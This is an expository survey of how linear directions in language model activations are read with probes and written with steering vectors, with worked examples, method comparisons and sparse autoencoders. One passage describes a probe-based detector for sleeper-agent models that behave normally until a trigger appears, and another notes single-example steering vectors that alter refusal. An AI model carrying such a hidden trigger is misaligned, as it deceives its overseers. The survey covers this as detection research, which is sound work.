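# What learned linear directions in language model representations mean: features, causal mechanisms or world models

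## Directions in activation space and three ways to read them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, then transforms those lists step by step into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, or of the things it describes, correspond to fixed directions in the space of these numbers. Examples include whether a film review is favourable, whether a statement is true and how far north a city lies. Such directions are often easy to find and manipulate, and much research on the inner workings of language models relies on them.

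Researchers disagree about what these directions show. A direction that tracks latitude may only allow an observer to read latitude from the model's activations. The model may also use that direction to compute its answers. The direction may even be one axis of something like a map, an organised representation of where places are that extends to places new to the model.

### From text to vectors

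A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. This vector is a fixed-length list of numbers, with several thousand entries in a large model. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that in "The winters in Oslo" the vector for "Oslo" can pick up that the subject is winters. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

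h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)), then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′),

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the numbers. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is its value for one token at one layer.

A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. To find how far an activation lies along it, one takes the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and that the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, tracked how favourable a review is. Let the activation at the end of "The film was wonderful" be (3, 1, 2) and the one at the end of "The film was dull" be (−2, −1, 2). The projections are

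- wonderful: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6
- dull: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2.0

Adding 4u, which is (2.4, 3.2, 0), to the second activation gives (0.4, 2.2, 2), whose projection is +2.0. The third number, which might encode that both sentences are about films, does not change.

A linear probe performs the first of these operations with a direction learned from examples. A researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, records the activations h, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. In steering, the second operation, the researcher adds a multiple αv of some vector v to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is running, and the remaining layers process the changed activations. A common choice for v is the difference-of-means vector, the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without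 it.

The rise from −2.0 to +2.0 in the example follows from arithmetic alone. Adding αu to any activation raises its projection on u by exactly α, even if the model makes no use of u. Whether the model then praises the dull film depends on the later layers, so a researcher has to check the output.

The example used the same vector for reading and for steering, which also needs justification. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects even when both are stored as lists of the same length. Suppose the first entry of every activation in the three-number model were ten times larger, and every later step divided that entry by ten before using it. The model's outputs would not change, but the steering vector would have to become (6, 0.8, 0) to have the same effect, and the probe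 would have to become (0.06, 0.8, 0) to give the same readings. The two vectors, which were identical, would now be about 78 degrees apart. We can't say which one is "the" sentiment direction until we specify which changes of coordinates count as merely redescribing the same model. Yao and colleagues conclude that "linear representation" covers a family of claims, each of which can be true or false separately.

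### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in a network that gave each word a vector, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if changing a word's gender meant adding a fixed vector. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how such findings led to the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic popularised the name in 2022, in a paper on small artificial networks. The survey counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

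In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak version is that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. Smith judged the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show what the rest of the network is doing.

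One of Smith's arguments comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and concerns knowledge that is not explicitly represented anywhere. A chess program that always moves its knights legally must embody the rule in some sense, but it need not represent the rule, because a collection of circuits and shortcuts could together produce the legal moves. A complete catalogue of the program's directions would then leave out part of what it can do. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Smith also narrowed the essay's claim about the weak version, saying the evidence had shown only that researchers can often find a direction for something.

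In its strong form the hypothesis amounts to an equation,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is the strength with which the present text expresses it. Two ideas sit together in that equation, and Chris Olah pulled them apart in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature has one dimension, so that a single number captures it. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and this has two components:

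- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, their vectors add up in the activation.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A feature present more strongly is the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

Olah considers linear behaviour the deeper idea. If features turned out to have several dimensions, most existing methods would need little change, whereas if addition or scaling failed in general, researchers would have to rethink even how they interpret a model's weights. (Experiments have since found exceptions to both.)

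The clarification grew out of work by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle. Because a circle needs two dimensions, they reject the claim that every feature lies along a line, but they keep the claim that activations are sums of features. A circle can still be linear in Olah's sense if moving outward from the origin through the point for Tuesday means "Tuesday, more strongly". A probe for Tuesday would find a usable direction, but the researcher might not notice the circle.

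A plain sum of vectors also cannot represent order. A small network can learn to reverse a sequence of digits, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2, but as Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, adding one vector for each digit gives the same total for 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. Each digit could have a separate vector for every position, but this would require a great many vectors with no stated relation among them. For natural language, which would need a vector for every word in every grammatical slot, the number looks unmanageable. Zhang and McCoy propose that models first bind each item to its role, by multiplying a vector for the item with a vector for the role, and then add the results. On simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, approximations built this way accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations of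 three large language models. That is a large share for such a simple formula, but it leaves a sizeable remainder, and the sentences all followed one template.

### What it takes to test the claim

The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, so a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues accept that counterexamples such as the circular representation of weekdays count against the strong version, but they doubt that the weak one, which most papers mean, deserves to be called a hypothesis. They propose asking whether features are linear one case at a time, with a named model, layer, feature and dataset.

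All four matter in practice. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on one test of analogies like the one about kings and queens, but fell below 30% on a larger test. Two studies of "gender" may concern different features if one examines word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other examines biased assumptions in sentences about nurses. The mathematical arguments that training should produce linear structure apply to the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest directions near the middle of the network. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch, and the last-layer theory does not justify methods used in the middle layers, even when papers cite it for that purpose. Results for one model may also not hold for its successor.

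Lee and colleagues then separate two claims that the literature often conflates. The first, *formation*, is about how text leads to an activation h. A feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and constant b, Wh + b predicts it with an average error on the chosen dataset no larger than a tolerance fixed in advance. The second, *use*, is about how the activation affects the output. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output as a real change in the feature would have. For example, one might claim formation for latitude if a linear map at layer 20 of a certain model gives the latitude of the cities on a certain list to within five degrees. To claim use as well, one would add that when someone shifts the activation for "Oslo" southward, the model answers as though Oslo were farther south.

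A probe's high score doesn't by itself show that a model's activations contain the information being probed for, or that the model uses it. The probe may have memorised which words go with which labels. To catch this, researchers run control tasks, in which they give words random labels and check how well the same probe learns them. If a probe passes this check, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) illustrates this point with a method by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a probe, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

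Removing a direction is also an imperfect test, because the information may not fit into one direction. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound rather than spelling ("a university" but "an hour"). The paper treats it as an open question whether information about the sound lies in one direction or several, and whether the model uses it to choose the article. If the information is spread over several directions, deleting one leaves the rest in place, so an unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model does not use it. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses that interventions can test. They add that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

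### Three readings of a direction

The word "feature" can blur the difference between these claims because researchers define it differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Many other authors use the word for anything that a probe can decode. The three readings below separate the claims, and the feature reading uses the weaker, probe-based sense. The example is latitude, since probes have recovered it from the activations of several models.

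| Reading | Claim about a latitude direction | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | An observer can read latitude off the activation for a place name. | A probe fitted on some cities gives the latitude of others, and does far better than a probe fitted to random labels. | On unseen cities the probe does no better than guessing, or it tracks something else, such as the continent. |
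| Mechanism | Later layers use the position along this direction, as latitude, to compute answers. | Shifting "Oslo" southward makes the model give it longer days in December and leaves its answers about Oslo's language alone. | Answers that depend on latitude do not change, or unrelated answers change just as much. |
| World model | The direction belongs to an organised account of where places are, which also governs new cases. | Answers about distance, daylight and routes agree with one another and shift together; a newly described town takes its place among the known ones. | The answers contradict one another, or the model ignores the stated position of the new town. |

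The first row is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built it in 2024 from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" and projected new activations onto the difference. The detector scored above 99%, meaning that it would almost always rank a prompt with the trigger above one without it. The researchers attributed this to the two kinds of activation lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction may therefore have had no special part in producing the bad behaviour, even though the detector worked.

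The possible refutations in the table are not equally conclusive. A probe that fails on unseen cities is conclusive for that model, layer and dataset, but only about linear readings. An intervention without effect is less conclusive, because transformers often carry the same information in several places and the answer may have come from another copy. The last row is the hardest to judge, because its claim covers how a model's answers to many questions fit together. A model might compare two latitudes correctly when asked which city is farther north, but work out distances from memorised pairs of cities without using latitude. That would support the mechanism reading for one kind of question and count against the world-model reading. A model could also have a consistent grasp of geography without a latitude direction, as Smith's chess program illustrates.

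### Three kinds of extrapolation

Evidence for the more ambitious readings tends to come from cases beyond those a researcher used to find the direction. There are three ways to go beyond those cases, all called "extrapolation".

A researcher can apply a probe outside the range of its training data. For example, they could fit a latitude probe on European cities between 35 and 60 degrees north, then try it on Nairobi and on Ushuaia, at the tip of Argentina. This tests, without changing the model, whether the linear relation between activations and latitude holds outside that range. If the predictions are wrong, the problem may be the probe, because its training data included no southern cities.

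Steering can push activations further than any text does. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) scales the added vector to a weak, intermediate or strong multiple of the average length of a set of ordinary activations. This makes strengths comparable between layers, but it does not guarantee that the result resembles an activation that some sentence could produce. In the three-number example, adding 40u to the activation for the dull film gives a projection of 38, while the two real sentences gave −2.0 and 2.6. A linear probe still outputs a number for such an activation, even if the number is impossible. For example, a latitude probe will output 140 degrees north if steering pushes the activation for "Oslo" far enough, although the pole is at 90. The probe's output does not show how the later layers process such an activation, which they were not trained on.

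Finally, the model itself can generalise from a few new examples given in the prompt or through further training. A researcher might state the distances from an invented town to three real cities, then ask about the town's climate or which country it is in. The researcher does not change the activations or extend a fitted line. Even a probe that was accurate for every city on Earth and steering that worked smoothly at every strength would not be enough to predict the model's answer.

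## How directions are extracted, and why methods disagree

All of these tests start from an estimated vector, and the estimate depends on the method. Three researchers with the same model and labelled film reviews could get three different "sentiment directions". Some of the disagreement is noise, but much of it arises because the methods solve different problems.

### Averages, classifiers and optimised vectors

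The simplest method, the difference of means, needs no fitting. With μ₁ and μ₀ as the average activations with and without the property, the vector is

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

Its variants differ mainly in their data. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several. Activation Addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many such pairs. Another variant uses the first principal component of the differences, which is the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them.

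Any average difference between the two sets of examples ends up in v. If the favourable reviews are also longer, v partly encodes length. Using pairs that differ only in the property reduces this problem, but the comparison set still matters. A "pain" vector computed against neutral sentences may not match one computed against other unpleasant experiences.

A linear probe is fitted to labels instead. With t = +1 for examples that have the property and t = −1 for the rest, ridge regression chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

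Σᵢ (tᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error and the second discourages large weights, more strongly the larger λ is. Logistic regression replaces the squared error with

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))),

which grows when the probe places an example confidently on the wrong side. Both kinds of probe need labelled activations, though not matched pairs. Neither formula contains anything about how the model would respond if someone moved its activations along w.

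A third approach makes that response the objective. The researcher steers with a vector v and adjusts it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise something like

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, v) + βD,

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the response the researcher wants, and D measures how far the steered model's predictions have drifted from its usual ones. This takes more computation, but it needs only prompts and desired responses, sometimes very few. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained on one example could change behaviour such as refusal across many other inputs.

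### A worked example

Suppose that activations had only two numbers. Favourable reviews average (1, 0) and unfavourable ones (−1, 0). Within each group both numbers have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

We can imagine that the second number tracks how emphatic the writing is, and that emphasis also raises the first number, whether the review praises or criticizes the film.

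The difference of means is (2, 0), along the first axis. If both groups follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the best possible linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. Here

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]], so Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44).

This direction lies about 39 degrees from the difference of means. It gives emphasis a large negative weight, even though the two groups are equally emphatic on average, because this subtracts the effect of emphasis on the first number. For example, an emphatic attack on a film might have activation (0.2, 1.5). The first number alone is positive, which suggests a favourable review. The classifier in effect computes 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.0 and correctly classifies the review as unfavourable. Over many reviews, the first axis misclassifies about 16% and the classifier about 5%.

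The ranking can reverse for writing. Adding (2, 0) to the average unfavourable activation gives (1, 0), the average favourable one. Bringing the first number to 1 along the classifier's direction requires adding (2, −1.6), which gives (1, −1.6). The review is now favourable but unusually flat. Fewer than one in 200 favourable reviews with that first number have a second number so low. The probe's score doesn't reveal the problem, because it is higher for this activation than for the average favourable review.

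So a good reading direction cancels whatever interferes with the signal, while a good writing direction reproduces the change that the property makes. Statisticians working on brain imaging call the first a filter and the second a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a formula from that field to convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the activations, pooled across both groups. In the example, that covariance is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and multiplying it by the filter (5.56, −4.44) gives (7.56, 0), which points along the difference of means.

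The example doesn't prove that the difference of means steers better, because it leaves out the later layers. If those layers also corrected for emphasis by computing the first number minus 0.8 times the second, a push of a given length would affect them most along the classifier's direction. Which direction steers better has to be settled by experiment.

The choice of penalty also affects the direction a probe finds. For two groups, ridge regression returns a vector along (Σ + κI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix and κ grows with the penalty λ. In the example, the angle between this vector and the difference of means is 39 degrees at κ = 0, 22 degrees at κ = 1 and 4 degrees at κ = 10. Two researchers may therefore report different probe directions just because they chose different penalties. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions can separate the groups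 perfectly. As its penalty shrinks, logistic regression tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups' nearest examples.

Angles of this size occur in real models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions found by logistic regression and the difference of means at each layer. For compassion, the two directions almost coincided, with an average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (about 37 degrees) in Qwen. The honest and dishonest examples overlapped more in Qwen, so logistic regression could improve the separation more by using a direction different from the difference of means.

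Image models allow a more controlled test, because a researcher can add a concept to a picture and see how the activations change. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and used artificial pictures of birds with interchangeable parts. At every convolutional layer of one network, classifier weights separated the pictures better, but the difference of means was closer to the change that the concept produced. They measured this change as the difference between activations with and without the concept. That measure favors the difference of means, but it is also the relevant one for anyone who wants to add the concept.

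### Control tasks

A probe can use anything in the activations that helps it predict the labels, as the classifier in the example used emphasis. This includes the identity of the word, which is why researchers check probes against random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check with probes that predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random tags its selectivity.

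| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

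Low selectivity may partly reflect what is in the activations, although this test attributes success on random labels entirely to the probe. The labels depend on word identity, which activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported this problem with its own method, which scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

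Researchers now design controls to rule out the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into a run without such reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. To rule this out, the control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

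A control task detects only the shortcut it was designed for. The sentiment classifier above could easily pass a test with random labels and still work poorly when its direction is added to the model's activations.

### Which vectors steer best

Comparing steering vectors is harder than comparing probes, because almost any vector changes the output if it is applied strongly enough. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, then compared vectors at strengths that caused the same disturbance. They tested directions ranging from the classifier to the difference of means by varying κ from the worked example, in units of the average variance within a group. They used three current models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

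For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe lay near κ = 1. Given a random pair of examples, one with the property and one without, it ranked them correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best at κ between 10 and 316, much closer to the difference of means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as steering with the difference of means did.

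It is less clear exactly where on the path steering peaks. For sentiment, the researchers estimated an intermediate direction on complete reviews and applied it to steering prompts, where it steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. When they matched the two kinds of text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred the directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's performance above chance, and the transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Directions for reading a concept may be more similar across models than directions for changing it, but the maps fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the loss.

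Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, also compared methods on multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing, and Sadeghi and Becker cite their analysis as favouring averaged differences. But averaged differences do not always steer best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model follows, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain text. The direction that best separated the cases, a variant of the difference of means, scored only 0.156 when used for steering. The average of four logistic probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530, and no single probe accounted for the gain. Steering scores can also mislead. One setting in the same experiments scored 0.276 before the researchers noticed that 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

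Vectors optimised by gradient descent do not have to match an average or a classification boundary. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that they steer better than differences of means and degrade text quality less. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a review of steering methods, rates optimised vectors higher for generalisation but difference-based vectors higher for efficiency with data and computation. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) adds that optimised methods are harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders supply another set of candidate directions, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found can outperform simple baselines.

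One could object that an optimised vector is artificial because it is found by searching for any vector that has the desired effect, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that real text produced. Hewitt doesn't accept this, and points out that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too. I think the objection has some force if the aim is to learn how the model represents a concept, but very little if the aim is only to control the model.

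Good steering results cannot establish which vector the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. For example, if later layers ignored the third number of an activation, adding (1, 0, 0) and adding (1, 0, 5) would have identical effects on the output. In their tests on several models and traits, adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector left it about as effective.

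### One geometry for reading and writing

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how the two kinds of direction relate at the end of the network, where the mathematics is simple. The model has a final activation h for the text so far and a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)).

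"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" starts from counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", whose outputs differ in only one concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't be switched into both languages at once.

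Park and colleagues then define three things that "linear representation" could mean. Under the subspace notion, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") all point the same way, along some vector r. The measurement notion concerns reading, and it follows in one line from the formula for the probabilities:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which is a positive multiple of h·r. So r works as a probe. Unlike a probe trained on ordinary text, it does not absorb accidental correlations, such as French passages in the training data being mostly about men.

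Under the intervention notion, the direction for gender is a vector s that, when added to h, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "roi" more likely relative to "king". This requires s·r > 0 for gender and s·r′ = 0 for the direction r′ of every concept separable from gender. In general, s is not r. For example, if gender has r = (1, 0) and French has r′ = (0.6, 0.8), adding (1, 0) to h raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 1 but also raises those of the French word by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 0.8 and leaves those of the French word unchanged.

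The causal inner product connects the two. It replaces the ordinary dot product with aᵀMb, where the matrix M is chosen so that separable concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, s = Mr for every concept, so we can calculate the writing direction from the reading direction. Training does not determine M because, as in the example from Yao and colleagues, rescaling coordinates can leave the model's outputs unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore assume that, if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French gives us almost no information about its gender. Many matrices are still possible, and they choose the simplest, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. Fisher's formula also uses an inverse covariance, but it is computed from a different set of vectors and does the opposite of what M does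 here, which is to turn a reading direction into a writing direction.

They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, 26 of 27 in all, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, which the gender direction could not do. When they moved the activation for "Long live the" along the writing direction for gender, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

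This result is clean, but it applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address earlier layers. No layers follow the final one, so the experiment cannot test whether later computation uses the direction. The effect of adding s follows from its dot products with the word vectors, so the experiment shows how the vocabulary is arranged, not whether the middle layers compute with gender.

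The method also needs concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and truthfulness has no such pair. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, avoid this requirement by returning to differences between activations. They rescale each difference to the same length before adding them up, so that a few large ones don't dominate the sum.

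Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more damaging criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Park and colleagues had found that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, and took this as evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is only 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes the word vectors still closer to right angles.

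*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the procedure of a follow-up paper by Park's group, which had examined categories such as mammals within animals. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", produced the same geometry, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. The paper also reports that words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

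The criticism also weakens part of the steering evidence, since steering in a random direction would tend to leave an unrelated concept unchanged too. But it does not explain why word pairs line up. When Park and colleagues computed a concept's direction, they left out each pair in turn, and the omitted pair still aligned with that direction far more closely than random pairs did.

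## Dictionaries of features and individual neurons

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which weakened some of the evidence from LLaMA-2. This also suggests how a model could represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. An activation might be the sum of a few directions from a very large set, each with a meaning that a person could name. This is the strongest form of the feature reading, because it implies that all of the model's concepts could be listed.

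### More concepts than dimensions

At most n vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other in n dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Researchers use the term superposition for when a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them along overlapping directions.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, but it needs to represent three features. It could place them 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text with only the first feature has activation (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A text with the first two features has activation (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If we count a feature as present when its dot product is above 0.25, we identify the features in both texts correctly. But a text with all three features has activation (0, 0), the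 same as a text with none, so the scheme works only if few features occur together.

A space with more dimensions has room for more features. In 4,096 dimensions, each feature present at strength 1 shifts the reading for an unrelated feature up or down by about 1/64. These shifts partly cancel, so k features together cause an error of about √k/64. With 16 features the error is about 0.06. With 1,024 it is about 0.5, which is too large to tell a present feature (1) from an absent one (0). Anthropic's researchers saw superposition arise in a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts.

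Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the limits. They start from the sum of scaled directions in the linear representation hypothesis, writing zᵢ for the strength of feature i and aᵢ for its direction, which they call its representation vector. Reading feature i with a probe vector bᵢ gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The last term is interference from the other features. If at most k of the m features are present at once, and any decoding algorithm is allowed, a classical result shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need more. For them, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k roughly doubles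 the dimensions needed when any decoder is allowed and roughly quadruples them for linear probes.

The square comes from requiring that every combination of k features be readable, even those in which all the errors have the same sign. Such combinations may be rare in real texts. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear function to the probe, which makes it resemble a neuron, doesn't help much.

The proof also shows that a feature's representation vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but not, as is commonly assumed, to their representation vectors. Two steering vectors can therefore lie close together while their concepts can still be read out separately. These results concern what a layer could store, so experiments are needed to find out what a trained model does store.

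### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of this kind, it should be possible to recover the directions without choosing the concepts in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular attempt. It is a second network, trained on activations recorded at one layer of the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

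f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c), ĥ = W_d f + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than h, often with tens of thousands of entries and sometimes millions. Training keeps most of them at zero for any given text by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for every feature in use. The columns of W_d have length 1 because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Each row of Wₑ is a reading direction and each column of W_d is a writing direction, and a feature's two directions can differ. After training, a person or another language model names a feature based on the texts where it is strongest.

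The best-known result dates from May 2024, when Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The response to photographs was strong evidence that the feature had a meaning beyond a particular string of letters. The self-description showed that later layers respond to the direction, although the experiment used a strength that no text produces.

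### What dictionaries miss

We can infer little about the millions of other features in a dictionary from one striking example. The features researchers find also depend on the dictionary's size, because a single feature tends to split into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. There is therefore no obvious number of features at which to stop. Splitting may be harmless if the narrower features are real subdivisions of the broad one.

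Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues named, is a more serious failure. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and "is the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one feature for each direction would use both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. Training therefore favours the merged feature. The "starts with s" feature still activates on "sun" and "salt", and a labeller would name it correctly, but it doesn't activate on "short". Deleting it to remove first-letter information from the model would leave that information in place for every absorbed word.

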